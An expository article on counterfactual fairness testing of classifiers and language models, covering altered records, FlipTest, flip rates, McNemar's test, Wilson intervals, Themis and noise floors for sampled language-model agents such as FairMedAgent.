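Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, write the procedure in one line. If gₐ is the function that turns a person's background u into a record x for group a, the altered record is

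x′ = gₐ′(gₐ⁻¹(x)).

The inverse gₐ⁻¹ recovers the background from the record, and gₐ′ builds the new record from that background. This works only if each record in a group corresponds to exactly one background. Guldogan and colleagues also assume that background is independent of group, an assumption they call standard in this literature. In Bob's case, independence means that locals and immigrants have the same distribution of U, so nationality must account for the whole average difference in income. If immigrants earn less partly because they are younger, and nationality did not cause their age, both the equation and the 0.7 are wrong.

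Often a record fits more than one background. The main example in *Counterfactual Fairness* is predicting law students' first-year grades. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) traces the data to a 1998 survey by the Law School Admission Council. Black and colleagues describe a causal model in which undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, both depend on race, sex and a hidden quantity called knowledge, which is independent of race and sex. Because grades and test scores also vary at random, many levels of knowledge fit the same student. Kusner and colleagues therefore infer a distribution of knowledge and generate new grades and test scores from it. This is why their definition compares distributions of predictions rather than single predictions.

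Suppose the tester assumes that income in thousands of dollars equals 25 + U, plus 4 for men. Beth's U is 2, so she would earn $31,000 as a man. With sex, relationship and income all changed, her log-odds are −3.1 + 0.2 + 3.1 = 0.2, and the lender approves.

| Beth's record | Sex | Relationship | Income | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Female | Wife | $27,000 | 0.475 | Refuse |
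| Label alone changed | Male | Wife | $27,000 | 0.525 | Approve |
| Linked field changed too | Male | Husband | $27,000 | 0.450 | Refuse |
| Income recomputed as well | Male | Husband | $31,000 | 0.550 | Approve |

Each of the three altered records tests something different. The record with only the label changed shows whether the entry for sex affects the score. The record with "husband" shows whether a man who sent in Beth's application would get the same answer she did. The recomputed record shows whether Beth would have got a different answer if she had lived as a man, provided that the income equation is right.

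The difference is largest for a blind model. Suppose the lender drops sex and relationship, and uses −2.8 + 0.1 × income in thousands. Beth's score is still 0.475, and changing her sex or her relationship value of "wife" doesn't affect it. Changing her income to $31,000 raises her score to 0.574, and the lender approves her.

People disagree about whether the lender should be held responsible for that difference. If women earn less because employers underpay them, a lender who relies on income passes the disadvantage on. But the lender can reply that a person with an income of $27,000 has less money to repay a loan than a person with $31,000, whatever the reason. Garg and colleagues mention a refinement, path-specific counterfactual fairness, which lets the tester specify which routes of influence are acceptable. A tester who considers income a legitimate basis for lending could then leave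 Beth's income at $27,000.

### Uncertainty about the causal graph

The final answer for Beth depends on the assumed $4,000 difference in pay. With the original model, she crosses the cutoff only if the difference is more than $2,000, and her record doesn't show the actual difference. A real dataset requires many such assumptions. Valério and colleagues note that ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different causal graphs.

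The tester uses a set of causal graphs instead of choosing one. They state only the assumptions that seem safe, for example that a person's arrests cannot cause their race. An algorithm then searches for graphs that fit the data under these restrictions, and repeats the search on many random resamples of the data. For each graph it finds, the tester fits the equations, builds the altered records and counts how many predictions change, then reports the average and range of these counts across the graphs.

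In an experiment on artificial data with two inputs, Valério and colleagues measured how many people with a negative prediction would get a positive one if their group changed. For the same logistic regression, the answer varied enormously with the assumptions:

| Assumption about the protected attribute | Average share switching | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0 to 60.0% |
| The two inputs cannot affect it | 57.9% | 50.0 to 66.7% |
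| It cannot directly affect one particular input | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |

A tester who relied on a single graph could have reported almost any of these figures with no sign of doubt.

The ranges were narrower on real data. For the COMPAS reoffending data, Valério and colleagues assumed that nothing else in a record could affect race, age or sex, and they trained classifiers without race. Among white defendants whom the logistic regression predicted would not reoffend, 26.5% would have been predicted to reoffend had they been African-American, with a range of 24.5% to 29.1%. For another type of classifier, the figure and both ends of its range were 28.8%.

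Such precision shows only that the candidate graphs agree with one another, so the method is better at exposing fragile conclusions than at confirming that a conclusion is correct. All the graphs use linear equations and assume that the data omit no common causes. If, for example, police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, and this affects prior convictions differently by race, every graph could be wrong in the same way.

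### Finding a counterpart in the other group

Black and colleagues designed FlipTest to avoid causal assumptions. They match each woman in the data with a man and compare the model's decisions for the two. They choose the pairs using **optimal transport**, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with the least total change. The method keeps paired records as similar overall as it can while making the women's counterparts, taken together, match the distribution of the men. The counterparts should therefore resemble records the model was trained on.

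The **flipset** is the set of people whose decision differs from their counterpart's. FlipTest separates those who did better than their counterparts from those who did worse, and lists the entries that differ most between people and their counterparts.

An exact matching is slow to compute for large datasets, varies a lot from sample to sample, and gives no counterpart for a new applicant. Black and colleagues therefore train a neural network to generate approximate counterparts. To check how much error this adds, they mapped a group onto a fresh sample from the same distribution. A perfect method would find no flips in this test, given enough data. They used 10,000 points from each sample and a deliberately erratic classifier, and found 167 flips in one direction and 148 in the other.

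In one test, researchers built a classifier using the Strategic Subject List, data that Chicago collected to identify people likely to be involved in violent crime. The classifier used only age and drug arrests, and they deliberately gave drug arrests too much weight because these correlate with race. It marked 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them became low risk when mapped to white counterparts. Of the 37,877 it marked as low risk, only four became high risk. The classifier did not receive race as an input, so changing only the group label would not have changed any predictions.

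FlipTest can also find unequal treatment when a model selects groups at similar rates. In an artificial hiring dataset, a model used hair length as a stand-in for gender to even out hiring, and it hired 27% of men and 30% of women. Among 10,000 women, FlipTest found 1,215 whom the model hired while rejecting their male counterparts, and 715 whom it rejected while hiring their male counterparts. These 715 women tended to have shorter hair and more work experience than the average woman. With an exact matching, the two counts would differ by about 300, the difference between the numbers of women and men hired. They differ by 500, so part of the result comes from the approximate matching.

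Unlike the others, this comparison shows how the model treats the person who occupies a similar place in the other group. That person may have a quite different record. In another artificial example, people in one group tended to have more prior arrests, and all 2,572 flips involved someone with more arrests than their counterpart, by an average of 1.44. Black and colleagues accept that if arrests are a good guide to reoffending, it makes more sense to compare people with similar numbers of arrests. They treat a flipset as a reason to investigate further and do not claim that it proves discrimination.

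On the law school data, the two approaches nearly agreed. Altered records from Kusner and colleagues' causal model produced 811 flips, and FlipTest produced 835, all in the same direction. Beth's example suggests why. If men's incomes have the same spread as women's but are all $4,000 higher, matching on income alone would pair Beth with a man who earns $31,000, the same income the causal equation gives. The result is weaker evidence that the approaches would agree on datasets where the groups differ in more complicated ways.

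### Whether race and sex can change on their own

A more basic objection is that "the same person with another race" may not describe anything. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it is wrong to detect discrimination by estimating the effect of changing the race of otherwise identical people. On this view, discrimination is a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. Kohler-Hausmann argues that identifying it requires an account of the social practices that make up a racial category and a moral theory of how people in that category ought to be treated.

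Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal graphs. Causal graphs rely on **modularity**, the assumption that a researcher can change one causal link and leave the others as they were. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example is a graph with arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass and to belief in papal infallibility. Modularity implies that all Catholics could replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a temple without changing what "Catholic" means. But the Mass and the Pope's role are part of what Catholicism is. Individual Catholics can skip Mass or reject the Pope's authority without changing this, because the category gets its meaning from society as a whole.

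Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex works in the same way. Causal analyses of the Berkeley admissions figures draw an arrow from sex to choice of department, as though sex existed separately and then caused women to apply to different departments. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the perception of mathematics as a male subject is part of what sex means socially. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would lack the particular wrong of sex discrimination, because earlobes have no social significance. Stripping sex of its social meaning therefore removes the reason to test whether it affects the decision.

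The usual reply is that prediction consistency requires changing only an entry in a file, not anyone's sex or race. Garg and colleagues give this reply to Kohler-Hausmann, saying that they alter identity words in text, not people's actual identities. Social scientists take a similar approach when they study human decisions. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), the predominant view in causal inference research defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, and commonly equates it with disparate treatment, the legal term for treating someone differently because of race.

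The reply is stronger for classifiers than for human decision-makers. A name on a résumé may suggest many things to an employer, so a researcher cannot be sure which affected the callback. A tester who changes one field in a classifier's input knows exactly what changed, and s(x, a′) is a definite number even if no possible person matches the record.

But this defence covers only claims about entries. It fully defends a test that changes only the label, but it doesn't support the claim that Beth would have earned $31,000 as a man, because that claim is about her life. FlipTest falls in between. It compares different people and makes no claim about who anyone would have been, but the tester must still decide which differences between them count.

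Changing linked fields also requires a judgement about which fields should change with the category. A tester who changes "wife" to "husband" but leaves occupation and working hours alone has decided that the word for a spouse should change with sex but that occupation and hours should not. Most people would accept that choice in a test of whether a lender's software responds to the sex on a form. The choice is much harder to defend if the lender cites the result as proof that it treats women fairly.

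## Estimating the test on held-out data

Once a tester has chosen how to alter a record, the remaining work is to run the model on many people's records and summarise the differences. This takes five steps:

1. Freeze the system, meaning the trained model, the software that prepares its inputs and the cutoff.
2. Take a random sample of held-out records from the kind of people the model will score.
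3. Make an altered version of each record for every other group label, and score all the versions.
4. For each person, note the score gap, its direction and whether the decision changed.
5. Summarise the results for the whole sample, and again for each original group.

With two labels, 0 and 1, the signed difference for person i is

dᵢ = s(xᵢ, 1) − s(xᵢ, 0),

and the score gap is |dᵢ|. If the tester also changes linked fields, each score uses the entries that go with its label. The usual summaries are the mean gap, the mean of the signed differences, the upper percentiles and maximum of the gap, and the **flip rate**, which is the share of people whose decision changes. With two labels, prediction consistency is one minus the flip rate.

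The tester needs several of these figures because an average can be small even when some people's scores change a lot. Suppose that changing the label moves the scores of 980 people out of 1,000 by 0.001 and the scores of the other 20 by 0.30. The mean gap is 0.007 and the 95th percentile is 0.001, which both look harmless, but the 99th percentile and the maximum are 0.30. If half the people in each set gain and half lose, the signed mean is zero.

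A person's score gap is the share of cutoffs at which the decision about them would change, so the mean gap is the flip rate averaged over every cutoff from 0 to 1. In the example, that average is 0.7%. The flip rate at the cutoff a lender uses may be much higher or lower, depending on how many people score near it. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that closeness to the cutoff is not itself a sign of unequal treatment, because it doesn't show whether the label had any effect.

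The signed mean shows which label gets higher scores on average, provided the tester always subtracts in the same order, such as the score as a man minus the score as a woman. Subtracting each person's original score from their altered score can hide the effect in a mixed sample. If a model adds 0.05 to every man's score, women gain 0.05 when the tester relabels them and men lose 0.05, so the average change is zero when there are equal numbers of each. Reporting results separately for each original group prevents this cancellation. It also shows whether one group has more people near the cutoff, and so more flips, which a combined rate would hide.

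A tester needs both a flip count and a signed test. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of language models that make clinical decisions, warns that a flip count doesn't show which way the predictions changed, while a signed test can miss effects that cancel across cases.

### Why the records should still be held out

The test is best run on held-out records, even though comparing two scores doesn't require outcomes. A model that has partly memorised its training data often gives the people in it scores close to 0 or 1. Few of them are then near the cutoff, so changing the label may flip fewer of their decisions than it would among new applicants. The formulas for sampling error below also assume that the records weren't used to build the model.

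The test does not need outcomes, so the held-out data can include records without them. A lender can use last week's applications, although it will not know for months or years whether those applicants repay. It can also include people it refused, who never had a loan to repay. Tests that compare real outcomes across groups have to leave out refused applicants or estimate whether they would have repaid.

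The held-out sample has to resemble the people the model will score. If a lender's customers mostly have scores near the cutoff, the flip rate from a national survey will be a poor estimate of how often changing the group label changes their predictions.

### More than two labels

With more than two labels, a tester has to decide what counts as consistent. Under **all-label agreement**, which Yurochkin and Sun used for their 50 variations of each comment, every version of the record must get the same decision. The **pairwise** rate is the share of people who get the same decision under both labels in a pair, averaged over all pairs.

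All-label agreement cannot rise as the tester adds labels, because each new label creates another version that has to match, and a person whose versions already disagree still fails. Galhotra and colleagues prove the corresponding result for adding characteristics. If a tester varies race as well as sex, the share of inputs for which some change alters the output cannot fall.

The effect can be large. Suppose a model gives every version of a person's record the same decision, except that 1% of versions, scattered independently across people and labels, get the opposite one.

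| Labels tested | All versions agree | Average agreement between two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| 6 | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 98.0% |

The all-label figure falls as labels are added, even though the model is equally inconsistent in every row, so figures from tests with different numbers of labels are not comparable. With real models the figure usually falls more slowly, because people close to the cutoff tend to fail under many labels at once.

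*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on hiring, lending and medical triage. It used names to signal three racial groups and two genders, which gives six versions of each profile and 15 pairs. Morla and colleagues made the pairwise rate their main measure because, if a model's output varies at random, the all-label flip rate rises with the number of groups even when the model treats them all alike. Score gaps have the same problem. They warn that their "mean absolute score difference", a name taken from earlier work, is the range from the lowest score to the highest across the six groups. That range tends to be wider than the gap between any two groups chosen in advance.

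The pairwise average, like Garg and colleagues' average score gap, can make a serious failure look small. If a model reversed every decision for one label out of 50 and treated the other 49 identically, the pairwise flip rate would be only 4% (49 of the 1,225 pairs), while all-label agreement would be zero. It is safest to report a separate flip rate for each pair or, when there are too many pairs to print, for each label against a common reference.

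Testing more labels on each comment does not increase the sample size. With 50 versions of each of 1,000 comments, the tester has 50,000 scores but still only 1,000 sampled comments. Treating the versions as independent observations would make the results look far more precise than they are.

### How common flips are

If a model always gives the same output for the same record, a single flip proves that its decisions depend on the group label, regardless of any significance test. Sampling error affects only the estimate of how common flips are among people outside the sample. A model with random output needs a further comparison, because two runs on an unchanged record may disagree.

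If m people out of n flip, the estimated flip rate is F = m/n. The textbook 95% interval is

F ± 1.96 √(F(1 − F)/n).

This works well when there are many flips. With 3 flips in 100 records it runs from −0.3% to 6.3%, and a negative rate is impossible. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), a study of name swaps in language models, uses the **Wilson interval** instead:

(F + z²/2n ± z √(F(1 − F)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

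For 3 flips in 100, the interval is 1.0% to 8.5%. For 30 flips in 1,000, the estimate is still 3%, but the interval narrows to between 2.1% and 4.3%.

When no decisions in the sample flip, the textbook formula fails because it gives an interval of zero width, however small the sample. A better upper bound is the highest true flip rate p that would still give a 5% chance of seeing no flips. The probability that none of the decisions for n independent people flip is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n.

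If a tester finds no flips among 100 people, they can be 95% confident only that the true flip rate is below about 3%. Verma and Rubin held out a tenth of the German credit data, which is 100 records. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 records without a flip, and a bank with a million customers could still have up to 1,000 people whose decisions depend on their label. The same reasoning applies to the largest score gap in a sample of n people. Some people in the population may have a larger gap, but the tester can be 95% confident that they make up no more than about 3/n of it.

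### The direction of flips

Once the tester has counted flips in each direction, **McNemar's test** shows whether the imbalance between them is larger than chance would explain. Let b be the number of people whose decision changes from yes to no, and c the number whose decision changes from no to yes. The null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject, is that the overall share of yes decisions is the same under both versions. If so, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The statistic is

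(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. People whose decisions stay the same do not enter the formula at all.

*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) applies the test to four kinds of model that predict whether people on parole will reoffend. The data come from a forecasting competition run by the US National Institute of Justice and cover 25,835 people whom Georgia released from prison to parole supervision between 2013 and 2015 (Mohler, 2024, *NIJ Recidivism Challenge Dataset*). The National Institute of Justice's *Putting the results into context* defines reoffending as an arrest for a new felony or misdemeanour within three years of the start of supervision.

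Joshi changed only the recorded race and compared the two predictions. These are the results for the 10,949 white people in the tables:

| Model | From "reoffend" to "not reoffend" | From "not reoffend" to "reoffend" | Flip rate | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 13 | 15 | 0.26% | 0.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 265 | 0 | 2.42% | Near 0 |
| Random forest | 136 | 153 | 2.64% | 0.33 |
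| Gradient boosting | 230 | 48 | 2.54% | Near 0 |

Linear discriminant analysis, like logistic regression, uses a weighted sum of the inputs. A random forest averages many decision trees, and gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

McNemar's test detects whether flips go mostly in one direction, so a model can fail prediction consistency badly and still have a high p-value. The random forest has the highest flip rate in the table, but its p-value is 0.33 because its 289 flips are nearly balanced between the two directions. Linear discriminant analysis has 24 fewer flips, but they all go in the same direction, and its p-value is so small that Joshi prints it as zero. A reader who took a high p-value as a pass would approve the random forest and reject linear discriminant analysis, even though it flips fewer people.

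The Wilson interval for the flip rate is 2.4% to 3.0% for the random forest and 0.18% to 0.37% for the logistic regression. These intervals are more useful than the p-values to a tester who wants to know how many people the label affects. The logistic regression has a higher p-value than the random forest, but it is the more consistent model because its predictions flip for only about a tenth as many people.

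Similar numbers of flips in each direction can also hide unequal risks. Valério and colleagues divide the flips in each direction by the number of people who could have flipped that way. The random forest predicted that 6,874 of the white people would reoffend and that 4,075 would not. Changing their race label reversed 2.0% of the predictions of reoffending and 3.8% of the favourable predictions. Although the two counts of flips are close, white people with a favourable prediction were nearly twice as likely to have it reversed as those predicted to reoffend.

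Joshi's results for the 14,801 Black people show why testers should keep the groups separate. When Joshi changed their race to white, linear discriminant analysis flipped its prediction for 354 of them, all from "not reoffend" to "reoffend". All 619 flips across the two groups therefore favour the version marked Black. A table that combined the groups and compared original with altered predictions would show 265 flips one way and 354 the other, which would make the effect look mixed.

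Joshi concludes that linear discriminant analysis and gradient boosting are not discriminatory and may show "reverse discrimination". A model fails prediction consistency whichever way its predictions flip, so both models fail. The direction of the flips also doesn't show which group fares better overall. Linear discriminant analysis made favourable predictions for 38.9% of white people and 34.0% of Black people. The race entry favours Black people in this model, but the other entries in their records outweigh it.

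#### Choosing a version of the test

When flips are few, the p-value depends on which version of McNemar's test a tester uses. The exact version uses the coin-toss model to calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that this version is too cautious and often misses real differences. The paper recommends the **mid-p** version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact version's two-sided p-value. Across 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs, the mid-p version's false alarm rate never exceeded 5%. The simple chi-squared formula's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, by at most 0.4 percentage points.

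Joshi also chose the mid-p version, but the printed p-values match a calculation that subtracts only half as much as it should. This barely changes the random forest's p-value, which should be 0.32 instead of 0.33. It matters more for the logistic regression's results for Black people, where 27 predictions improved and 14 got worse when Joshi changed race to white. Joshi gives a p-value of 0.052, just short of significance, while Fagerland and colleagues' formula gives 0.044 and the exact test gives 0.060.

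A result this close to the threshold deserves little weight in any version of the test, because Joshi ran the test eight times, once for each combination of model and group, and more tests produce more false alarms. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring audit with 90 combinations of measure and altered characteristic. At a 5% threshold, 90 tests would produce four or five false alarms on average even if none of the characteristics affected the software's output. Yashwant and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of flagged results that are false alarms.

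#### What cross-validation measures

Joshi used 250-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into 250 parts and training each kind of model 250 times, leaving out a different part each time and testing on it. Every person's prediction comes from a model that was not trained on that person, but the tables combine predictions from 250 different models of each kind rather than one fixed model.

The logistic regression's results show signs of this. A single logistic regression that gives race one fixed weight moves every white person's score in the same direction when their race changes, so all its flips must go the same way. Joshi's table has 13 flips in one direction and 15 in the other. Most likely, the weight on race was close to zero and changed sign from one training run to the next. If so, the balanced result describes a set of models, each of which would have favoured one race, even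 if only slightly.

The 250 models are not independent either, because any two share 248 of their 249 training parts, or 99.6% of their training data. An interval such as the random forest's 2.4% to 3.0% therefore describes roughly how Joshi's training method behaves on this population. It doesn't show how much the flip rate would vary if someone trained the model on a fresh set of parolees. A parole board that wanted to know the flip rate of the model it uses would have to freeze that model and test it on records left out of its training.

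The article also gives the dataset's size as 250,000 observations, about ten times too many. The flip tables total 25,750 records (250 parts of 103 each), 85 fewer than the number of people Mohler gives. The error doesn't affect the flip rates and p-values above, which come from the counts in the tables.

### Searching for violations

Sampling real records is a good way to measure how common flips are, but it is likely to miss rare ones. If changing the label changes the decision for one applicant in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including such a person. Other methods can be used to search for flips outside the sample.

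Galhotra and colleagues built a tool, Themis, that generates its own records. The user supplies a schema, which lists the inputs a program accepts and the values each can take. Themis picks a random value for every input, with all values equally likely, and runs the program. It then tries the other values of the characteristic under test until the output changes or no values remain. The **causal discrimination score** is the share of generated records for which the output changed, so it uses the all-label form of the test.

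Themis keeps sampling until the margin of error given by the textbook formula above falls below a limit the user sets. If no record has flipped, that formula gives a margin of zero, so only a minimum sample size protects against stopping too early. The 3/n bound would be a safer rule in that case.

Galhotra and colleagues ran Themis on twenty classifiers trained on the Adult and German credit data. Twelve used methods for avoiding discrimination, including a decision tree designed not to discriminate by gender. The tree's rates of positive decisions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing gender altered the decision for 11.27% of generated records. These figures imply that about 5.9% of the decisions changed in one direction and 5.4% in the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the overall rates.

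Galhotra and colleagues also prove that the difference between group rates cannot exceed the causal score when both cover every possible input. Several of their own estimates violate this limit. One classifier, for example, has a difference of 8.90% by gender but a causal score of 7.20%. These violations must come from sampling, so differences of a point or two in their results mean little.

Themis can also search for combinations of characteristics that affect many decisions. It starts with single characteristics and moves on to larger sets. Adding a characteristic can't lower a set's score, so once a set exceeds the user's threshold, Themis can skip every larger set that contains it. This reduced the number of tests for causal discrimination by a factor of 148 on average, or 26 by the geometric mean, which depends less on a few extreme cases.

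For one classifier, changing race alone altered 0.05% of decisions, but letting both race and country of origin vary altered 98.1%. Part of the increase may come from the number of versions of each record that are compared. The Adult data have about forty countries and five racial categories, or roughly 200 combinations per record, and a decision counts as altered if even one combination gives a different result.

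These percentages describe possible inputs, not people, so a 17-year-old widow with a doctorate counts as much as a typical applicant. Galhotra and colleagues defend the wide search, arguing that testing only realistic inputs may hide discrimination. They also let users supply their own records or specify how often each kind of input occurs, and call the result "apparent" discrimination. Themis gives no confidence level for that result because the result's accuracy depends on how well the user's records represent the real population. A lender that wants to know how many applicants are affected can solve this problem by testing a random sample of its own held-out applications.

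Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, start from real records and change each one in small steps. Each step goes in the direction that most increases the model's **loss**, a measure of how far the score is from the true outcome. A penalty discourages changes that make the person less similar to the original, but the similarity measure ignores differences linked to race or sex, so the method can make those changes without penalty.

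Write y for the person's outcome, ℓ for the loss and Φ(x, y) for the record at the end of the search. The null hypothesis is that, averaged over the population,

E[ ℓ(s(Φ(x, y)), y) / ℓ(s(x), y) ] ≤ δ.

Maity and colleagues set δ at 1.25, by analogy with the four-fifths rule, so the search may raise the loss by a quarter on average before they call the model unfair. From n records the tester calculates the average ratio Sₙ and its standard deviation Vₙ, and then

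Tₙ = Sₙ − 1.645 Vₙ/√n.

If Tₙ is above 1.25, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the model is fair. In large samples, the test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a model that meets the standard, provided the audit records are independent of the model. This limit holds for any number of search steps, but a short search may miss real violations.

This test can also detect a model's use of proxies. On the Adult data, Maity and colleagues trained a neural network without race or gender, but its average Tₙ over ten repetitions was 3.68, and they rejected it every time. A method for equalising results between groups raised the average to 5.71. The training method that Yurochkin, Bower and Sun designed for individual fairness gave an average of 1.02, and Maity and colleagues never rejected that model.

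A model can pass the test even when its output depends considerably on the sensitive input. In a simulation where the only fair weight on that input was zero, the test accepted weights up to about 1.5. The result also depends on how accurate the original score was. With the standard logarithmic loss, lowering the score of someone who repays from 0.60 to 0.55 raises the loss by a factor of 1.17, while the same 0.05 drop from 0.99 to 0.94 raises it by a factor of 6.2. Maity and colleagues acknowledge that very small losses make the average ratio erratic and the test less likely to detect unfairness.

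Unlike a flip rate, the test also requires the tester to know the outcomes and be able to calculate the model's slopes. Maity and colleagues therefore think it is most suitable for investigators inside a company. Because the test relies on slopes, it doesn't apply directly to decision trees.

Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *fAux*, object that this kind of search can end at records unlike any real data, and they make the same criticism of FlipTest's generated counterparts. They instead train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs, and compare its slopes with those of the model under test at the original record. They flag a person's treatment as unfair if the changes that would make that person look more like a member of another group also change their score. This avoids unrealistic records but has the same limits as other measures based on slopes.

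## Separating the label's effect from random variation

A single flip doesn't prove that the group label matters unless the model always gives the same record the same answer. Language models usually don't, because they assign a probability to each possible next word and pick one at random. The same model may approve an application on one run and refuse it on the next, so some flips would happen even if the tester changed nothing.

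Training is also partly random. A bank that trains a model twice on the same data can get two different predictions for the same customer. A flip found in either model is still valid for that model, but the next version may produce a different result for that customer.

### The noise floor

Suppose a language model decides on loans. It approves a certain applicant with probability p under one group label and q under the other. A tester who runs each version once sees a flip if the first answer is yes and the second no, or the reverse. The expected flip rate is

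p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Two runs of the same version can disagree as well. They do so with probability 2p(1 − p) under one label and 2q(1 − q) under the other. This rate of disagreement with nothing changed is the **noise floor**, and its average over the two labels is

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q).

The flip rate expands to p + q − 2pq and the average floor to p + q − p² − q². Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², or (p − q)². *Instability Floors* derives this result and explains what it implies for small effects.

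Suppose an applicant's chance of a loan is p = 0.3 with one label and q = 0.4 with the other. The expected flip rate is 0.18 + 0.28 = 0.46, and the floor is 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45. Changing the label moves the applicant's chance of a loan by ten percentage points but adds only one point to the flip rate. A flip rate of 46% may look alarming even though nearly all of it is noise, and a flip rate close to the floor is not evidence that the label has no effect.

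The tester has to measure the floor under both labels. Two runs of the version with a 0.4 chance of approval disagree 48% of the time, which is more than the flip rate. If the tester measured only that floor, changing the label would appear to make the model more stable.

### Comparing averages

The difference between approval rates is p − q, without the square, so it is much easier to detect. Suppose 1,000 applicants all have the probabilities above, and the tester runs each version of each record once. The expected number of flips is 460, compared with 450 from noise alone, and the standard deviation is about 16. The expected numbers of approvals are 300 and 400, a difference of 100 with a standard deviation of about 21. McNemar's test uses the same information. It would typically compare 180 flips in one direction with 280 in the other, giving a statistic of 21.7 against a threshold of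 3.84.

The tester needs about 170 applicants for the difference in approval rates to reach 1.96 standard errors, but about 9,500 for the excess flips to reach that threshold, even if the tester already knows the floor exactly.

If the tester can get the model's probabilities, comparing them is better still because it avoids sampling. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-32B classify 4,472 short biographies as describing professors or nurses. Swapping the gendered words flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a harmless rewording of the same length. But changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This shift rarely changed the answer because the log-odds varied widely between biographies, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20. With a smaller model and fewer biographies, the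 measures based on final answers no longer detected the effect.

Averages still miss effects that cancel because the label helps some people and harms others. *Instability Floors* compares such effects with uniform ones in a simulation, using McNemar's test with one run per version:

| Number of cases | Detected when every shift is +0.10 | Detected when half are +0.10 and half −0.10 |
|---|---|---|
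| 16 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 94.4% | 5.2% |

To find effects that cancel out across people, the tester needs to run each version several times for each person. Yang and colleagues collected ten answers to the original and ten to the altered version of each of 100 patient cases. They measured how far apart the two sets of answers were for each case and averaged the results. This distance is never negative, so opposite effects in different cases both raise the average. They then shuffled each case's 20 answers between the two versions 10,000 times to see how large the average gets by chance. For free-text answers, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares the two sets by how similar the texts are in meaning.

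A tester who controls the sampling can also remove the noise. Suppose the model approves an applicant whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below the approval probability. If both versions use the same random number, the decisions differ only when that number falls between 0.3 and 0.4. The flip rate is then 10%, which is the score gap |p − q|, and the noise floor is zero. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to whole passages of text and uses it to look for bias. Setting the same random seed is not enough, because the two inputs can differ in length, which puts the random draws out of alignment. The method also requires access to the model's sampler, which most companies that sell model access don't provide.

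### FairMedAgent: how often a clinical agent disagrees with itself

*Instability Floors* introduces FairMedAgent, a program for testing clinical agents, which are language models that take a series of actions instead of answering one question. The agent reads about a fictional patient, rates the urgency, orders tests, receives the results, decides whether to admit the patient, prescribes and writes up the case. Bellibatlu, Singh and their co-authors gave the agent 16 of these cases and ran each case ten times without changing a word.

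Ten runs make 45 pairs for each patient and action. Across six yes-or-no actions the agent disagreed with itself in 374 of 4,320 pairs, a floor of 8.7%, with a 95% interval of 5.6% to 11.7%. The floor depended heavily on the action:

| Action | Noise floor |
|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 2.2% |
| Prescribe any opioid | 2.5% |
| Refer to another service | 7.5% |
| Rate as highly urgent | 7.6% |
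| Admit to hospital | 14.2% |
| Advise caution about controlled drugs | 17.9% |

The agent had no criteria for the last action, so some of that 17.9% may come from a vague question. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and action. In the other 21, a pair of runs disagreed about 40% of the time, so a flip there is weak evidence that the label had an effect, regardless of the overall rate of random disagreement.

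Five other models had floors between 2.5% and 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range, so a tester can't assume that similar models have similar floors.

Setting the **temperature** to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next word, reduces random variation but doesn't always eliminate it. At this setting, three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer stopped giving different answers to the same input. A model on a company's servers still gave different answers in 2.3% of pairs, down from 10.0%. Such servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the rounding in the model's arithmetic.

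If the hospital will run the agent with sampling on, a test at temperature zero also tests a different system. Suppose changing the label raises the chance of admission from 0.45 to 0.55. With sampling, this adds ten percentage points to the admission rate for such patients, but at temperature zero it reverses the decision every time. A rise from 0.3 to 0.4 has the same effect with sampling and none at temperature zero. Taking a majority vote over five runs cut the main model's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, but this too tests a different system if the hospital will rely on single runs.

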